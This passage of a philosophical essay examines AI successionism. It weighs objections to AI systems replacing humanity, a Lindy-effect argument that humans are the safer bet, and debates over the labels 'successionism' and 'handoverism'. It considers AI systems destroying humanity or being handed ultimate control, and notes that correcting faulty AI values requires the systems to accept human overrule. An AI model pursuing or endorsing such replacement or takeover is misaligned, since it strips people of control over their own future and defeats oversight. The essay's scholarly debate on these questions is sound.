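Parents also look after their children, and many children later look after their parents. Selection would not by itself give AI systems a similar concern for people, because Hamilton's rule explains care only between relatives. Developers would have to build that concern in or reward it. Children normally inherit when their parents retire or die. If a son threw his parents out of their home, his being their son would make it worse. The comparison therefore supports only a slow, voluntary handover to systems that care for the people they replace.

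### Harm, partiality and the loss of particular things

Even if a successor passed all these tests and was conscious, happy, inventive and kind, people could still object to being replaced by it for at least three reasons.

The most obvious objection is the harm to people now alive. If AI systems killed them, that would be wrong for the same reasons as any other killing, and the AI systems' happiness would not excuse it. But this objection depends on how replacement happens. If people freely chose to have fewer and fewer children over several centuries, AI systems could inherit a nearly empty planet without anyone being killed. Some harm might remain even then. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that many of our activities matter to us only because we expect other people to live after us. A scientist working on a cancer treatment that will take a century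 to develop would have little reason to continue if she knew there would be no patients. AI systems could carry on some human projects, but they would have little reason to carry on hers.

The second objection is that we may favour our own kind. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) recounts a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, when Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in about 1970, and Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Both used the word to mean giving less weight to a being's interests merely because of its species, and they compared it to racism.

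Part of this charge is correct. If an AI system can suffer, its pain is as bad as equal pain in a human, and being made of silicon no more changes that than having fur does. Other things being equal, a future with many happy AI systems would be better than an empty one. Someone can accept all of this and still ask why humans should give up their own future.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humanity in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. He thought that nothing, including humanity, is important or unimportant to the universe, and that we judge what matters from within human life. He also thought that comparing loyalty to humanity with racism was weak. People openly give "she is a human being" as a reason for helping someone, but racists seldom give "he is white" as their only reason and usually add false claims about intelligence or character.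 Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who arrive to manage the Earth and decide that the planet would be better off without us. If some humans accepted the aliens' reasoning and helped them, he thought it would be fair to ask which side they were on.

Singer replied in *Speciesism and Moral Status* (2009) that people have asked this question before, in wars and ethnic conflicts, to silence anyone who doubts that their own side is right. His objection is serious when loyalty is used to excuse harming others, but weaker when loyalty is a reason to keep what one has. Parents may spend their savings on their own daughter instead of on a cleverer stranger, but they may not rob the stranger. Similarly, people may decline to create a successor or to give it power, while accepting that it would have interests of its own if it existed. Their position is strongest before any successor exists,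 because a being that nobody has created cannot complain of being left out.

Partiality also leaves open how much we may change ourselves. The bioethicist Nick Agar holds that our values depend on what we are, so we have no reason to want capacities that would turn us into something else. James Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, considers this a weak argument against gradual, democratic enhancement of humans but a strong one against creating alien machine minds. Hughes was one of four writers Agar criticised in 2010, and he still disagrees with Agar about enhancement.

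The third objection concerns particular things that people value. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that if something is valuable, we have a reason to keep it even when we could replace it with something a little better. Someone who would exchange a friend for a slightly kinder and funnier one does not really value the friend. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, Erik Hoel describes the barstools, jokes and election posters of Pompeii, and a "thread" that connects us to its people. A successor could preserve the ruins perfectly without finding any of the jokes funny.

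Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement can outweigh this reason, and some parts of human life, such as malaria, are worth losing. But the objection still favours adding to the world over replacing what is in it. In the discussion of *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, one reader sympathetic to some forms of succession would gladly see a much-improved forest replace many poorer ones, but not every forest on Earth, because variety has value too.

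### Whether humanity is the better bet

Someone with no loyalty to humans might still want humans to stay in charge, because humans may be more likely than AI systems to keep developing. Every human descends from a line of survivors billions of years long, while AI systems are recent designs. The Lindy effect is a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to last. In its simplest form, something that has existed for T years has a T/(T + t) chance of existing for another t years. By this formula, *Homo sapiens*, which is about 300,000 years old, has an even chance of lasting another 300,000 years, while a ten-year-old civilisation of AI systems would have an even chance of lasting another ten.

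Intelligence might not make up for the shorter record. If every ant were replaced with a new kind that was as clever as a pigeon but had no instinct to dig nests, leave scent trails or feed the young, the new ants would soon die out. AI systems could likewise lack some trait that lasting success requires. One such trait might be changing by the right amount between versions. A system that altered itself too little would stagnate, while one that altered itself too freely might gradually break down.

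The Lindy rule is crude because it assumes that we know nothing about a thing except its age. But we also know that humans have had nuclear weapons only since 1945, and that AI systems could start with most of what humans have learned. The rule also measures only survival, and by that standard bacteria would rank above both humans and AI systems. The more persuasive part of the argument is that AI systems might destroy humanity but fail to build a civilisation that flourishes for a million years, since destroying humanity is probably easier.

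A successionist could reply that AI systems should keep some humans alive as a reserve. That would help with many problems, but not with a fault in the systems' own values, because correcting it would require the systems to let the humans overrule them. Still, the argument gives a powerful AI system a reason to spare us even if it isn't fond of us. The statistician Olle Häggström and three co-authors collected such reasons in a 2023 letter to future AI systems, which Chakrabarti's *Epistle to the Successor* (2025) updates.

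### The dispute over the word "successionism"

Häggström and Samuel wrote about AI successionism in 2026, and Samuel's article brought the term to a wide audience. Torres objects that the label leaves out people who hope for transformed humans instead of newly built machines, so readers may not realise that they also look forward to a world without our species.

Some prominent people are hard to classify. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) gives the example of the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive. He then said yes, and added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Few of today's humans would recognise themselves in the result, though he is not asking for machines to replace us. Samuel mentions similar people she met at the symposium, transhumanists who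 hoped to keep an improved version of humanity going.

Torres distinguishes creating a posthuman species from letting it replace humanity. People who accept the first and reject the second hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks this view is hopeless in practice, because unmodified humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted. That is a prediction about competition, and it could be wrong for the reasons that apply to step 5, such as property rights or a small overlap in resources. Someone who wants to upload their own mind and expects their neighbours to live on undisturbed may be naive, but they do not favour extinction. Torres is right, however, that anyone who proposes a posthuman future should have to explain what would protect everyone else.

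A newer label is "handoverism", the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls it mainstream among effective altruists, who have considerable influence in AI companies. Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports it, but Williams argues that Amodei's writing suggests otherwise. Williams also cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo, which does not come from a survey, that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community favours a handover.

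Handoverism and successionism overlap but are not the same. A handover to a benevolent AI could leave every human alive and comfortable. People can also expect a handover without welcoming it. One employee of a large AI company accepts much of Sutton's forecast but does not share his pride. He told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived and feared human extinction more.
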